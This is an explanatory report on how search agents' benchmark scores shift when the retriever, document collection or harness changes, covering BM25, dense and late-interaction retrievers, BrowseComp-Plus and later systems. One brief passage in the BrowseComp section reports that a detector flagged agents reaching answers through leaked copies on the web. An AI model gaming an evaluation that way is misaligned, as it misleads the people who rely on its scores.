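# How search agents perform and behave in unfamiliar retrieval environments

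## What is a search agent, and what makes a retrieval environment unfamiliar to it?

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by querying a search tool over several steps and reading the results. Earlier systems usually searched once. Software fetched a few passages based on the user's question and gave them to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A search agent writes every query itself and decides when to stop. Xi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM-based Deep Search Agents*, count the Deep Research products of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity among the leading commercial examples.

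A search agent's retrieval environment consists of a corpus, a retriever and an interface. The corpus is the collection of documents that a search can find. The retriever is the method that ranks those documents for a given query. The interface is the set of tools, prompts and output formats that the model uses to send queries and get results. An agent's benchmark score in one environment may not hold in another.

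In an invented example, a user asks a search agent, "Which instrument did the mother of the engineer who designed the Skerrow lighthouse teach?" No page states the answer in those terms. The agent first searches for *Skerrow lighthouse designer* and reads in a harbour board's history that the engineer was Ivor Penhale. It then searches for *Ivor Penhale engineer parents* and finds a biographical note, which describes him as the son of Nora Penhale, a music teacher, and places his childhood in Velmouth. The note doesn't mention her instrument, so the agent searches for *what instrument did Nora Penhale teach*. It finds an old newspaper notice with the sentence "Mrs Penhale gave cello lessons in Velmouth for thirty years" and answers that she taught the cello.

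*From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu et al., 2026) formalizes this loop. At step *t* the agent draws an action from its policy, $a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, h_t)$, where $q$ is the question and $h_t$ is the history of earlier actions and their results. The environment returns an observation $o_t$, which joins the history, and after the last step the agent answers from the question and the full history. Each query therefore depends on the results of the queries before it. If the first search had returned a different lighthouse, the agent would have spent the other two searches on the wrong family.

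### BM25 and dense retrieval

Whether the third query finds the newspaper notice depends on the retriever. BM25, a formula that grew out of the Okapi search system at City University in London, scores a document by the query words it contains and ignores their order. It remains the standard lexical (word-matching) retriever. For a query $q$ and a document $d$,

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

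The sum runs over the words $t$ of the query. $\text{IDF}(t)$, the inverse document frequency, is large for a word that few documents contain and small for a common one. A usual version is $\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\right)$, where $N$ is the number of documents in the corpus and $n$ is the number that contain the word. $f(t,d)$ counts how often the word occurs in the document. The fraction grows with that count but never passes a fixed limit, so the tenth use of a word adds very little to the score. $k_1$, often between 1.2 and 2, sets how quickly the gain shrinks. The last part of the denominator compares the document's length $|d|$ with the corpus average, avgdl, so that long documents do not score higher merely because they contain more words. $b$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the strength of that correction.

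Suppose the third query is run on a corpus of 100,000 documents, of which 20 contain *Penhale*, 2,000 contain *instrument* and 5,000 contain *teach*, with $k_1$ set to 1.2 and all documents of average length. The notice shares only the surname with the query and scores about 8.5. A handbook for music teachers that uses *instrument* and *teach* five times each scores about 12 without mentioning any Penhale. Five such handbooks would fill a five-result list and leave the notice out. With the query *Penhale Velmouth*, the notice scores about 16 (if 50 documents contain the town's name) and the handbooks score zero.

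A dense retriever is designed to compare texts by meaning. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) used one neural network, $E_Q$, to turn a question into a vector of 768 numbers, and another, $E_P$, to do the same in advance for every passage in the corpus. A passage's score is the dot product of the two vectors, $\text{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p)$, and the retriever returns the passages that score highest. Training raises a question's score with the passage that answers it and lowers its score with other passages. The question and passage need not share words. For example, the paper describes a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* that is answered by a passage about an actor who played "the villain Sauron". BM25 cannot connect the two expressions, but a dense retriever can place them close together.

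By the same mechanism, the query *what instrument did Nora Penhale teach* should land near a sentence about cello lessons. But if *Penhale* hardly occurred in the training data, the vectors may barely reflect the name, and notices about other people's cello lessons will lie just as close. The query *Penhale Velmouth*, which is ideal for BM25, is then a poor one because it contains only rare names.

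*Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) measured this weakness with plain questions built from Wikidata facts, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" BM25 returned a passage containing the answer in its top twenty results for 72.0% of the questions, while Karpukhin and colleagues' dense retriever did so for 49.7%. For questions about birthplaces, the figures were 75.3% and 25.4%.

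Dense retrievers have improved a good deal since. *Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval* (Yuan, Yuan et al., 2026) reports that a small modern one, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, ranked documents better than BM25 on nine of eleven question sets and slightly worse on the other two. But the best way to word a query still depends on the retriever. BM25 did best with keywords and Qwen3-Embedding with questions, while Contriever, an older dense retriever trained on pairs of text spans from Wikipedia, did best with long descriptive text that resembled the target document.

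### BrowseComp and the live web

Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released BrowseComp, a widely used test of search agents, in 2025. It contains 1,266 questions, which the agent answers by searching the live web. The answers are hard to find but short, so a grader can check a reply against a reference. *WebForge* (2026) lists early scores ranging from 0.6% for GPT-4o to 51.5% for OpenAI's Deep Research. By October 2026, Steel.dev's leaderboard showed Kimi K3 at 91.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 90.8%.

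Claude Opus 5's leaderboard score also depends on much besides the model. The agent had tools for searching, fetching pages and running code, and a budget of ten million tokens (word fragments). The software compacted its working context at 200,000 tokens, and another model, Opus 4.7, graded the answers. All this belongs to the harness, the software around the model that supplies the interface, manages the context and sets the budget. The technical report on the Arabic-centred model family *Jais 3* (2026) says that its BrowseComp scores are not strictly comparable because harnesses vary between developers. On its *BrowseComp* page, OpenRouter instead holds the model fixed and varies the search engine, the request format and the search budget to see how much the set-up contributes.

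Nobody can repeat a run on the live web exactly, even with an identical harness. Pages change, redirect, disappear or start to block visitors, as *LongSearchEval* (2026) notes of the addresses its agents cited. *WebForge* cites a measurement that 12% of a sample of tasks on real websites had expired within a year. *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that the reference answer can become wrong when the underlying facts change, and it expects tests that screen out automated visitors to become more restrictive. Some failures therefore have little to do with the model. *ScholarGym* (2026) cites a finding that runs of report-writing agents often failed because of blocked pages and timeouts.

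The ranking also changes in ways that outsiders cannot see. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *BrowseComp-Plus* that commercial search services are black boxes over a constantly changing web, so readers cannot tell whether a good score reflects a good agent or a good search engine.

Benchmark answers also leak onto the web that the agents search. Anthropic revised its BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved detector, built to find answers reached by unintended routes, flagged more of them. The best single-agent score fell only from 83.97% to 83.73%, a difference of three questions.

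A fixed-corpus benchmark removes most of these difficulties by storing the documents, so that every agent searches the same ones. To build BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model the BrowseComp questions with their answers and had it find web pages supporting each clue. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking whether the pages were sufficient, and searched for others where they were not. To make the search harder, the team broke each question into about seven simpler ones, sent these to Google and stored the results as distractors. The benchmark has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, with an average of 6.1 supporting documents per question.

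Relevance judgments are labels that identify which documents support each question. They let researchers measure evidence recall, the share of the supporting documents that the agent's searches returned, which can't be measured on the live web. Researchers can then tell whether an agent failed to find the evidence or found it and still answered wrongly. They can also change the retriever while keeping everything else the same.

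Testing on a stored corpus also has drawbacks. The 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus are what remained of the original 1,266 after the team dropped those for which o3 gave no usable evidence, those with pages that would not download, and those whose evidence the annotators could not complete. This selection alone could make a model's scores on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus differ. The corpus is also small compared with the web, and the team fetched every document in it with some benchmark question in mind. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) instead runs its search tool over general web crawls, namely ClueWeb22 and a FineWeb crawl of more than 180 million documents. But no stored corpus reproduces the constant change that a deployed agent has to cope with. The position paper *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) therefore treats controlled and live tests as complementary,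 with neither able to replace the other.

### Four kinds of shift

An environment with a fixed corpus is the same for every agent but can be more familiar to some than to others. It is unfamiliar to an agent when it differs from the environments the agent was trained in, and it can differ in four ways.

The documents may be unlike those the agent learned on. An agent that learned to search Wikipedia may have to search a company's financial reports or a hospital's patient records, which look nothing like the biographical note on Ivor Penhale. The ranking method may change while the documents stay the same, as when BM25 replaces a dense retriever. The interface may also change while the documents and ranking stay the same. The standard search tool of Chen and colleagues returned five results, each cut to its first 512 tokens, while the *Jais 3* developers ran the same benchmark with an additional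 tool that opens a whole document. An agent used to opening whole documents would have to work from snippets in the first set-up, and an agent used to snippets might not use the extra tool in the second.

Lastly, the results may differ in quality or language from those the agent saw in training. If the top result in training was nearly always reliable, the agent may have learned to answer from it immediately. This habit causes few errors until the top result is out of date, or is a page in Welsh about a different Penhale.

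These shifts rarely occur alone. Moving an agent from the live web to BrowseComp-Plus changes its documents, its ranking method and usually its interface at once, and a weaker retriever by definition returns worse results. Huang and colleagues ask researchers studying generalisation to state which condition they changed, whether retriever, corpus, tools or budget. A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without this information.

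Developers of commercial models rarely disclose what they trained an agent on, which makes it even harder to tell whether a retrieval environment is unfamiliar to it. Xi and colleagues can report only that OpenAI and Google used proprietary reinforcement learning (training by reward) for their deep-research products. A reasonable guess is that the search tool used a commercial web engine, since Yuan and colleagues observe that most work on such agents optimises for a single engine of that kind. But a laboratory could have trained its model with BM25 over a million private files, and BM25 would then be familiar to that model. For commercial models, we can therefore often only presume that an environment differs from the one used in training.

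Familiarity also comes in degrees, because a model may have read about a retriever it has never used. When Yuan and colleagues told a model that it was writing queries for BM25 and let it choose its own strategy, it settled on keywords early in training. They attributed this to the many descriptions of BM25 in the model's pretraining data. The model also drifted towards keywords when told it was writing for Contriever, although keywords worked less well there than document-like text.

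### Harder or unfamiliar?

An agent may score lower in a new environment because the environment is harder, not because it is unfamiliar. For example, BrowseComp-Plus is harder with BM25 than with the dense retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B. When the full question is the query, BM25's first five results include 1.2% of the supporting documents, compared with 14.5% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. An agent trained on BM25 from the beginning would face the same shortage. Unfamiliarity accounts only for the part of the loss that training in the new environment would remove.

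The birthplace questions of Sciavolino and colleagues show how to separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, though for a retriever rather than an agent. The dense retriever's accuracy of 25.4% could have meant either that rare names are too hard for vectors or that the retriever had not met this type of question. The team then trained it further on at most 8,000 other birthplace facts, which shared no words with the facts in the test. Accuracy rose to 73.9%, almost level with BM25. Since the test questions and the underlying text had not changed, most of the gap must have come from the unfamiliar question type. But the extra training lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 62.8% on Natural Questions, the set of real Google queries on which the retriever was first trained. Outsiders can seldom run this kind of test on a commercial agent, because they cannot retrain it.

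An unfamiliar retrieval environment can also be easier than the familiar one. *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (2026) describes models trained to pick software tools from a large catalogue, with BM25 as the retriever. When the researchers replaced BM25 with a dense retriever called COLT, without retraining the models, the success rate rose at every model size. But COLT's developers had trained it on the same catalogue, which made the new environment easier. Unfamiliarity may still have hurt performance, since models trained with COLT from the start might have done even better.

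In 2025, Chen and colleagues listed as an open question whether an agent that searches documents would perform as well after switching to a different retriever. An agent optimised with BM25 has been trained with a retriever that matches exact words and, on hard questions, returns little of use. An embedding-based tool would give it more to read, but the agent would still write the queries it learned to write for BM25.

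## How far do scores move when only the ranking method changes?

In the first BrowseComp-Plus results, replacing BM25 with a strong dense retriever raised accuracy by 6 to 22 points, depending on the model. Later experiments showed that BM25 can do much better than it did there, and that some newer models depend less on the retriever.

### The questions, documents and search tool

To gather evidence for BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues had o3 fill in a table listing each clue in a question, a page that supported it and the relevant text. o3 produced nothing usable for 124 of the 1,266 BrowseComp questions, and the team dropped another 137 because at least one cited page did not exist or would not download. For the remaining 1,005, the student annotators marked the passage that supported each clue and judged whether a person could answer the whole question from the documents. If not, they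 searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. After this check, 830 questions remained. When the annotators checked samples of one another's work, they agreed more than 80% of the time on average.

The annotators also labelled the documents that contain the answer itself, which Chen and colleagues call gold documents. The average question has 6.1 supporting documents, of which 2.9 are gold. A gold document need not state the answer outright. For example, a page that lists a researcher's papers counts if the question asks how many papers the researcher has published.

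Most of the 100,195 documents are distractors, because Chen and colleagues stored up to 100 Google results for each simpler question derived from the originals. Many distractors therefore cover the same subject as one of the clues and probably share some of its words, so an agent can't rule them out by topic. Chen and colleagues warn that some distractors may contain unlabelled evidence. They also note that using o3 to help build the collection may have favoured pages that o3, which they later tested, finds easily.

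The standard search tool returns five results and shows the first 512 tokens of each. That is about a quarter of the median document's length, and a tenth of the documents run to roughly 14,000 tokens or more. For 86.5% of the questions, at least one gold document gives the answer within its first 512 tokens. For the rest, an agent could retrieve every supporting document and still not see the answer. The agent also may not see why a page matched, because BM25 can rank a page highly for a paragraph near its end.

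### BM25 against a dense retriever

Chen and colleagues tested ten models with this tool, using BM25 in one set of runs and Qwen3-Embedding-8B in another. The table shows the results for five of them. Search-R1-32B is an open model trained by reinforcement learning to use a search tool.

| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches per question with BM25 | Searches per question with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
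|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Search-R1-32B | 3.9% | 10.4% | 1.8 | 1.7 |

All ten models scored higher with the dense retriever than with BM25, but the gains varied widely. Claude Opus 4 more than doubled its score, while GPT-5 gained 14.2 points from a much higher starting score. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 9.6 points and so fell behind Opus 4, which it had beaten with BM25.

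With the dense retriever, the models searched about as often as with BM25, making at most two fewer searches per question, but each search returned more of the evidence. Opus 4's searches found 23.0% of the supporting documents with BM25 and 50.8% with the dense retriever, while GPT-5's found 61.7% and 79.0%. For nine of the ten models, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1 percentage point for each additional point of evidence recall.

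Searching more often barely changed how much one model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120B, gained from the dense retriever. The *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard*, hosted by the open-source retrieval project Tevatron, lists this model at several levels of reasoning effort. At low effort it searched about twice per question and gained 15.8 points. At high effort it searched about 19 times and gained 14.9, because the extra searches raised its scores with both retrievers by similar amounts. GPT-5 and o3 searched more than 20 times per question, so they could have made up for poor rankings by trying again, but the gpt-oss-120B results suggest that persistence doesn't explain why some models gained less than others. The cause may be something else, possibly the way each model words its queries.

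The gap also depends on which dense retriever replaces BM25. Chen and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding with the open model Qwen3-32B as the agent. Accuracy rose from 3.5% with BM25 to 4.1% with the 0.6-billion-parameter retriever, 7.8% with the 4-billion version and 10.4% with the 8-billion version. Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question on average, so it had little chance to benefit from any of them.

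### BM25 with different settings

In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) asked whether BM25's low scores in earlier experiments came from the method itself or from how it was configured. Their search agent, Pi-Serini, scored 74.6% with GPT-5 and BM25. When they regraded the original GPT-5 runs with their own judge model, BM25 scored 58.3% and the dense retriever scored 73.0%, slightly below Pi-Serini with BM25. With the newer GPT-5.5, Pi-Serini reached 83.1%.

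Part of the change was in BM25's two parameters. In the Anserini search toolkit, the default for $k_1$, which controls how quickly repeated words stop adding to the score, is 0.9. Hsu and colleagues set it to 25. In a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word count 1.7 times as much as a single occurrence under the default, and 7.4 times as much under the new setting. They also raised $b$, the strength of the length correction, from 0.4 to its maximum of 1. If a word occurs $f$ times in a document that is $L$ times the average length, its inverse document frequency is now multiplied by

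$$\frac{26f}{f+25L}\approx\frac{f}{L}$$

as long as $f$ is much smaller than $25L$. The retriever then ranks documents roughly by how densely they use the query words. Under the default settings, a very long page that mentions each query word once in passing can outrank a short page about the subject. The new settings make this much less likely, which matters in a corpus whose documents average more than 5,000 words.

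Hsu and colleagues changed only BM25's two parameters, keeping GPT-5.4 and the rest of Pi-Serini fixed, and accuracy on 100 questions rose from 64.0% to 82.0%. This is strong evidence that the default parameters had limited BM25's performance, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The sample was small and apparently easy, since the same agent scored only 73.3% on all 830 questions. The team also chose the parameters by testing them on 100 questions from the benchmark. Two parameters can't store the answers, but values that suit this collection of long web pages may work badly on shorter texts.

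Pi-Serini also differs from the original agent in its interface. Each search retrieves up to 1,000 documents, stores the ranking and shows excerpts from the top five. The agent can page further down the list or open a document and read it in sections. The model is prompted to use short keyword searches, which suit BM25, and to browse the current results before rewriting its query. After 210 seconds the harness blocks the search tools and prompts the model to answer, and it ends the run at 300 seconds.

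The high recall from deeper lists includes documents that the agent never saw. With GPT-5.5, Pi-Serini's searches "surfaced" 94.7% of the supporting documents, meaning that they appeared somewhere in the stored rankings, but the agent saw excerpts from only 73.6%. In tests with GPT-5.4, lengthening the list from five documents to 1,000 raised the surfaced share from 70.5% to 95.8%, while the share whose excerpts the agent saw peaked at 74.7% with a list of 50. The models rarely looked further down a ranking, and GPT-5 did so about once in every five questions.

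In the original experiments, the agent saw every document that a search returned, so the fair comparison is with the documents that Pi-Serini displayed. With Pi-Serini, GPT-5 saw 62.7% of the supporting documents, compared with 61.7% in the original BM25 run and 79.0% in the original dense run. Its accuracy was 16 percentage points higher than in the original BM25 run, although it saw hardly more of the evidence. It also made fewer searches per question, 11.1 compared with 23.2.

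Better ranking can explain the drop in searches. The higher accuracy is probably due in large part to the other changes, especially being able to read beyond an excerpt. GPT-5 opened documents about four times per question in Pi-Serini, and in a separate test by Chen and colleagues, a tool for reading whole documents raised GPT-4.1's score by eight points. But reading tools don't fully explain the gain, since GPT-5.4 had them in both halves of the parameter test and still did much worse with the default BM25.

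Pi-Serini therefore overturns the claim that BM25 cannot support a strong search agent on this benchmark. It doesn't show that BM25 is as good as a dense retriever, because Hsu and colleagues ran no dense retriever inside Pi-Serini. A dense retriever might have gained just as much from longer lists and a reading tool. Comparisons between harnesses can also make BM25 look too strong. Hsu and colleagues cite another team's score of 45.1% for GPT-5.2 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B in a different harness, while the same model reached 70.5% with BM25 in Pi-Serini. Because both the harness and the retriever changed, this gap doesn't show that BM25 is 25 points better than a dense retriever.

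### Newer models and the current state of the benchmark

The best way to judge whether the gap has narrowed is to compare paired runs, in which the same model uses both retrievers in the same harness. *Self-Evolving Search Index* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides such pairs for several newer models, and Tevatron lists others. The table compares these pairs with those for earlier models from the same developers. Its last column shows how far the number of wrong answers fell when the dense retriever replaced BM25.

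| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gain in points | Fall in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% | 17.5 | 21% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 61.9% | 68.4% | 6.5 | 17% |
| Kimi K2 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 | 24% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 51.0% | 60.0% | 9.0 | 18% |
| GLM-4.6 | 27.7% | 48.2% | 20.5 | 28% |
| GLM-4.7 | 33.3% | 50.2% | 16.9 | 25% |

The gap in points has shrunk by more than half for Gemini Flash and Kimi, and by less for GLM. This is partly because a model that already answers most questions has fewer left to gain. The fall in wrong answers has changed much less. Small models still depend heavily on the retriever. In tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.4-nano scored 36.5% with BM25 and 52.2% with the dense retriever.

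Some of these runs use different judge models to grade the answers, but this has only a small effect on the scores. Tevatron added Qwen3-32B as a judge in case GPT-4.1 became unavailable. GPT-5 with the dense retriever scored 71.7% under one judge and 70.1% under the other.

Changes to the run itself can matter far more. Tevatron lists BM25 and dense retriever results for gpt-oss-120B at high effort from both August and December 2025. The BM25 score rose from 29.2% to 43.6%, about as much as switching to the dense retriever would have added, and the dense score rose from 44.1% to 57.0%. The model made more than twice as many searches in the December runs. The gap between the retrievers shrank only slightly, from 14.9 points to 13.4.

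The best scores of 2026 come from systems that combine several improvements, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B is no longer the strongest retriever. In March, LightOn's *The Bloated Retriever Era Is Over* (2026) reported 87.6% for GPT-5 with Reason-ModernColBERT, a retriever with only 149 million parameters. It uses late interaction, which keeps a separate vector for every token instead of compressing a whole text into one. For query vectors $h_i$ and document vectors $v_j$, the score is

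$$s(q,d)=\sum_i \max_j\, h_i^{\top}v_j$$

The retriever finds the best match for each part of the query anywhere in the document, then adds up the match scores. This keeps some of BM25's sensitivity to individual words, such as a rare surname, while allowing different words with similar meanings to match.

BM25 has also remained competitive, though with help from other methods. *Question's Gambit* (Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage before Pi-Serini's usual loop. The model first splits the question into an average of 9.6 clues. GPT-4.1 expands each clue using words from documents that BM25 finds for it, and BM25 then searches for each expanded clue. A neural reranker, a model that scores each candidate document against the full question, picks the best five out of about 2,500. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 83.1% to 90.5%. The system is no longer purely lexical, because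 the reranker chooses the agent's first five documents. The time limit also tripled to 900 seconds, although Hsu and colleagues had found that even an hour added only one point for GPT-5.4 on their 100 questions.

Hamidi Rad and colleagues traced the 79 questions that GPT-5.5 still got wrong. In three cases, no gold document appeared in any ranking. In 44, one appeared but the agent never looked at its excerpt. In nine, the agent saw the excerpt but didn't open the document, and in 23 it opened or cited a gold document and still answered incorrectly. They conclude that the main problem now lies in how the agent selects and uses evidence. But a ranking can run to 1,000 documents, and an agent can't reasonably be expected to find one at position 600. In many of those 44 cases, a better retriever might have moved a gold document into the first five.

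*CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reached the highest score, 94.9%, with GPT-5.4 in November. It finds 300 passages with a dense retriever, AgentIR-4B, reranks them with Reason-ModernColBERT, and shows the agent a short snippet from each of the best ten. The agent can ask for more text around a snippet, and CORE substitutes brief references for snippets it has already shown.

Vuong and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in two other open-source harnesses, Tongyi DeepResearch and OpenResearcher, over the same AgentIR-4B index. Both ranked passages identically, but GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% in one and 91.5% in the other. The open model Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B scored 65.7% and 79.9%. Changing only the harness therefore moved the score by as much as 14 points, the same as GPT-5's gain from changing retrievers in 2025. CORE's lead is harder to attribute because CORE changed both the ranking and the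 interface. When Vuong and colleagues added its parts one at a time with the Tongyi model, reranking and snippets together raised accuracy from 62.6% to 70.8%, and the context features then raised it to 80.1%.

A score of 94.9% leaves only 42 of the 830 questions wrong. GPT-4.1 scored slightly lower, at 93.5%, when Chen and colleagues placed the supporting documents directly in its context. LightOn's *Agent-ModernColBERT* page describes the benchmark as nearly solved by its March result. The strongest systems now make so few errors that BrowseComp-Plus can barely measure improvements in their retrievers, which is one reason researchers have begun moving its questions to much larger corpora.

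The retriever appears to matter even less in code search. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) studied how agents find the files they need to edit, and counted a task as correct when the agent changed exactly the right set of files. Over 96 tasks, a given model's success rate varied by only about 0.04 between plain text search, a lexical index, a dense index and a router that chose between methods. On 30 of those tasks, the success rate ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across four set-ups with three different models. Code may be a special case, because it is full of exact names that an agent can search for directly. The low success rates also leave less room for a retriever to make a visible difference.

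### Difficulty and fit

Changing the retriever affects both how hard the environment is and how well it suits the queries the agent tends to write. Claude Opus 4's 20.6-point gain could come from either.

Lee and colleagues showed that BM25 struggles on this corpus partly because of the text it is given to match. They added index entries to each document, each a short description of its contents, and scored the document by its best-matching entry. A language model wrote the entries, tested them with invented queries and revised those that failed to distinguish the document from its neighbours. The model had no access to the benchmark's questions, and the documents themselves stayed the same. When both retrievers used the new index, BM25 beat Qwen3-Embedding-8B for all four models tested. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 76.0% with BM25 and 70.6% with the dense retriever, and GPT-5.4-nano scored 64.9%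 and 59.3%. Like the parameters in Pi-Serini, the new entries may help by keeping relevant words from being buried in long documents.

There is also evidence that scores depend on how well the retriever and the agent's queries fit each other. LightOn adapted its late-interaction retriever to agent-written queries, which can include some of the agent's reasoning. According to LightOn's *Deep Research is now Open* (2026), the adapted version improved on Reason-ModernColBERT by roughly 10% on BrowseComp-Plus with the same number of parameters. In Pi-Serini, Hsu and colleagues instead adapted the queries to the retriever by telling their agents to write short keyword queries for BM25. Neither result isolates the effect of fit, because LightOn's retriever received additional training and Pi-Serini changed much else.

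Researchers could partly separate the effect of the ranking method from the effect of the queries by sending every query that Opus 4 wrote while using BM25 to the dense retriever. Because the queries would be the same, any additional evidence would come from the ranking alone. Comparing those results with the dense retriever's results for the queries Opus 4 wrote while using it would show how much Opus 4 gained by searching differently. Neither comparison would show how well Opus 4 could have used BM25 after training with it.

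## What happens when the documents are replaced or multiplied?

Adding documents to a corpus lowers some agents' scores and raises others', depending on the retriever. Corpus size is also a poor guide to difficulty, since agents have scored higher when searching 553 million web documents than when searching six million Wikipedia articles, though the questions differed. Translating the evidence into another language reduced accuracy more than any increase in corpus size tested so far.

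### Adding FineWeb to BrowseComp-Plus

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested whether the small size of their corpus distorted the results. They kept the questions and relevance judgments of BrowseComp-Plus and added a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The corpus grew from 100,195 documents to 9,771,311, which is nearly a hundredfold increase, although their paper describes it as roughly tenfold.

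| Measure | Original corpus | With FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in BM25's first 100 results | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Evidence in Qwen3-Embedding-8B's first 100 results | 47.7% | 37.6% |
| Accuracy of Qwen3-32B with BM25 | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| Accuracy of Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| Accuracy of Search-R1-32B with BM25 | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Accuracy of Search-R1-32B with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 10.4% | 8.3% |

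The first two rows use the full question as the query. A dense retriever scores each document using only the document's vector and the query's, so new documents can move the old ones down the ranking but cannot change their order relative to each other. Measured recall can't rise, since all the new documents count as irrelevant in the judgments. Both agents also answered fewer questions correctly, so any useful evidence the FineWeb pages may have contained did not make up for the pages they displaced.

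BM25 weights each word by its inverse document frequency, which depends on the whole corpus. Chen and colleagues think the larger collection gave better estimates of how rare each word is. Suppose *lighthouse* occurs in 2,000 of the original documents, many of which came from Google searches about the benchmark's subjects, and in another 2,000 of the FineWeb pages. Its inverse document frequency rises from 3.9 to 7.8, while that of a word such as *published*, found in 30% of the documents in each collection, stays at 1.2. The informative word therefore counts for much more relative to the uninformative one in the enlarged corpus.

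The added documents' shorter length may also have helped. The FineWeb pages average about 1,000 tokens, while the original documents average more than 5,000 words, so adding the pages sharply lowers the average length that BM25 uses to adjust its scores. Long documents then lose more of their score, and repeated words count for more. Hsu and colleagues later moved BM25's parameters in the same direction and improved results a great deal. Part of the improvement from the added pages may have come from making up for poor default settings, in which case a well-tuned BM25 would gain less from them.

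Chen and colleagues concluded that the original corpus was large enough because the dense retriever remained ahead of BM25. But with Qwen3-32B, its lead shrank from 6.9 points (57 questions) to 1.7 (14 questions). The two agents were among the weakest in the study, and each averaged fewer than two searches per question. An agent that searches twenty times has more chances to find a page that the added documents have pushed down the list, so stronger agents might have lost less. The FineWeb pages were also easier to rule out than the original distractors, because nobody had selected them to resemble the questions. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) has since used the same method on a smaller scale, adding 900,000 FineWeb-Edu documents and testing on 100 of the questions.

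### Moving questions to a corpus built for something else

The enlarged corpus still contains all the evidence that the BrowseComp-Plus annotators gathered. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) replaced those documents with ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents that NVIDIA assembled for training language models. Its documents are short, with a median of 614 tokens, and about 40% of them have an exact or near duplicate. *CMASS* added nothing to ClimbMix, so it could keep only the questions whose evidence was already there.

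The questions come from BrowseComp-Plus and three other benchmarks: HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from more than one Wikipedia article; DeepSearchQA, where the answer is often a complete list; and Total Recall QA, where the answer is often a count or another figure calculated over a set of items.

An agent, in most cases Claude Opus, first splits each question into hops, the separate facts that lead from the question to its answer. The invented lighthouse question from the start of this report has three hops: Ivor Penhale designed the Skerrow lighthouse, Nora Penhale was his mother, and she taught the cello. The agent then searches ClimbMix with BM25, rewrites its queries when necessary and reads whole documents until it has grounded each hop, meaning it has found a passage that establishes the fact. Evidence from the source benchmark, the live web or the model's memory may guide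 the search but doesn't count as grounding.

Next, an auditing agent looks for rival answers. For example, if a second engineer had rebuilt the Skerrow lighthouse, the question might have two correct answers. The agent must find evidence that each rival fails some condition in the question, and can't dismiss one just because it finds no information about it. A second agent then searches for rivals the auditor missed, and a third checks what the second finds. Questions that ask for lists or totals need especially careful checking, because one missing member makes the reference answer wrong. In those questions, about 35% of the hops serve only to exclude candidates.

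One of the paper's authors then reviews the question, the quoted passages and the decisions about rivals, and accepts the question, rejects it or sends it back for repair. Another agent checks the accepted version, except for HotpotQA.

The audits found many faults in the original benchmarks. The team dropped a HotpotQA question about how many times Margaret Atwood has been shortlisted for the Booker Prize because its stored answer predates her 2019 shortlisting. A Total Recall question counted Louisa May Alcott's siblings as two, omitting a brother who lived only two days. The team changed "siblings" to "sisters" and kept the answer.

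The October 2026 version has 423 questions: 80 from BrowseComp-Plus, 68 from Total Recall QA, 71 from DeepSearchQA and 204 from HotpotQA. The team left 243 unchanged, reworded, narrowed or loosened 157, and changed the answers to the remaining 23. Of the 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions, 37 are unchanged.

### Results on ClimbMix

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 9B. The harness follows Pi-Serini's design but uses BM25 with default parameters. A search returns five documents with previews of up to 500 characters, and a second tool shows the first 200 lines of a document. In the table, a hop counts as grounded if at least one returned document supports it.

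| Questions from | Model | Accuracy | Evidence recall | Hops grounded | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-6.1 Sol | 85.0% | 12.1% | 75.5% | 21.5 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 27.5% | 4.2% | 31.4% | 23.5 |
| | Qwen 3.5 9B | 16.3% | 4.4% | 31.4% | 49.9 |
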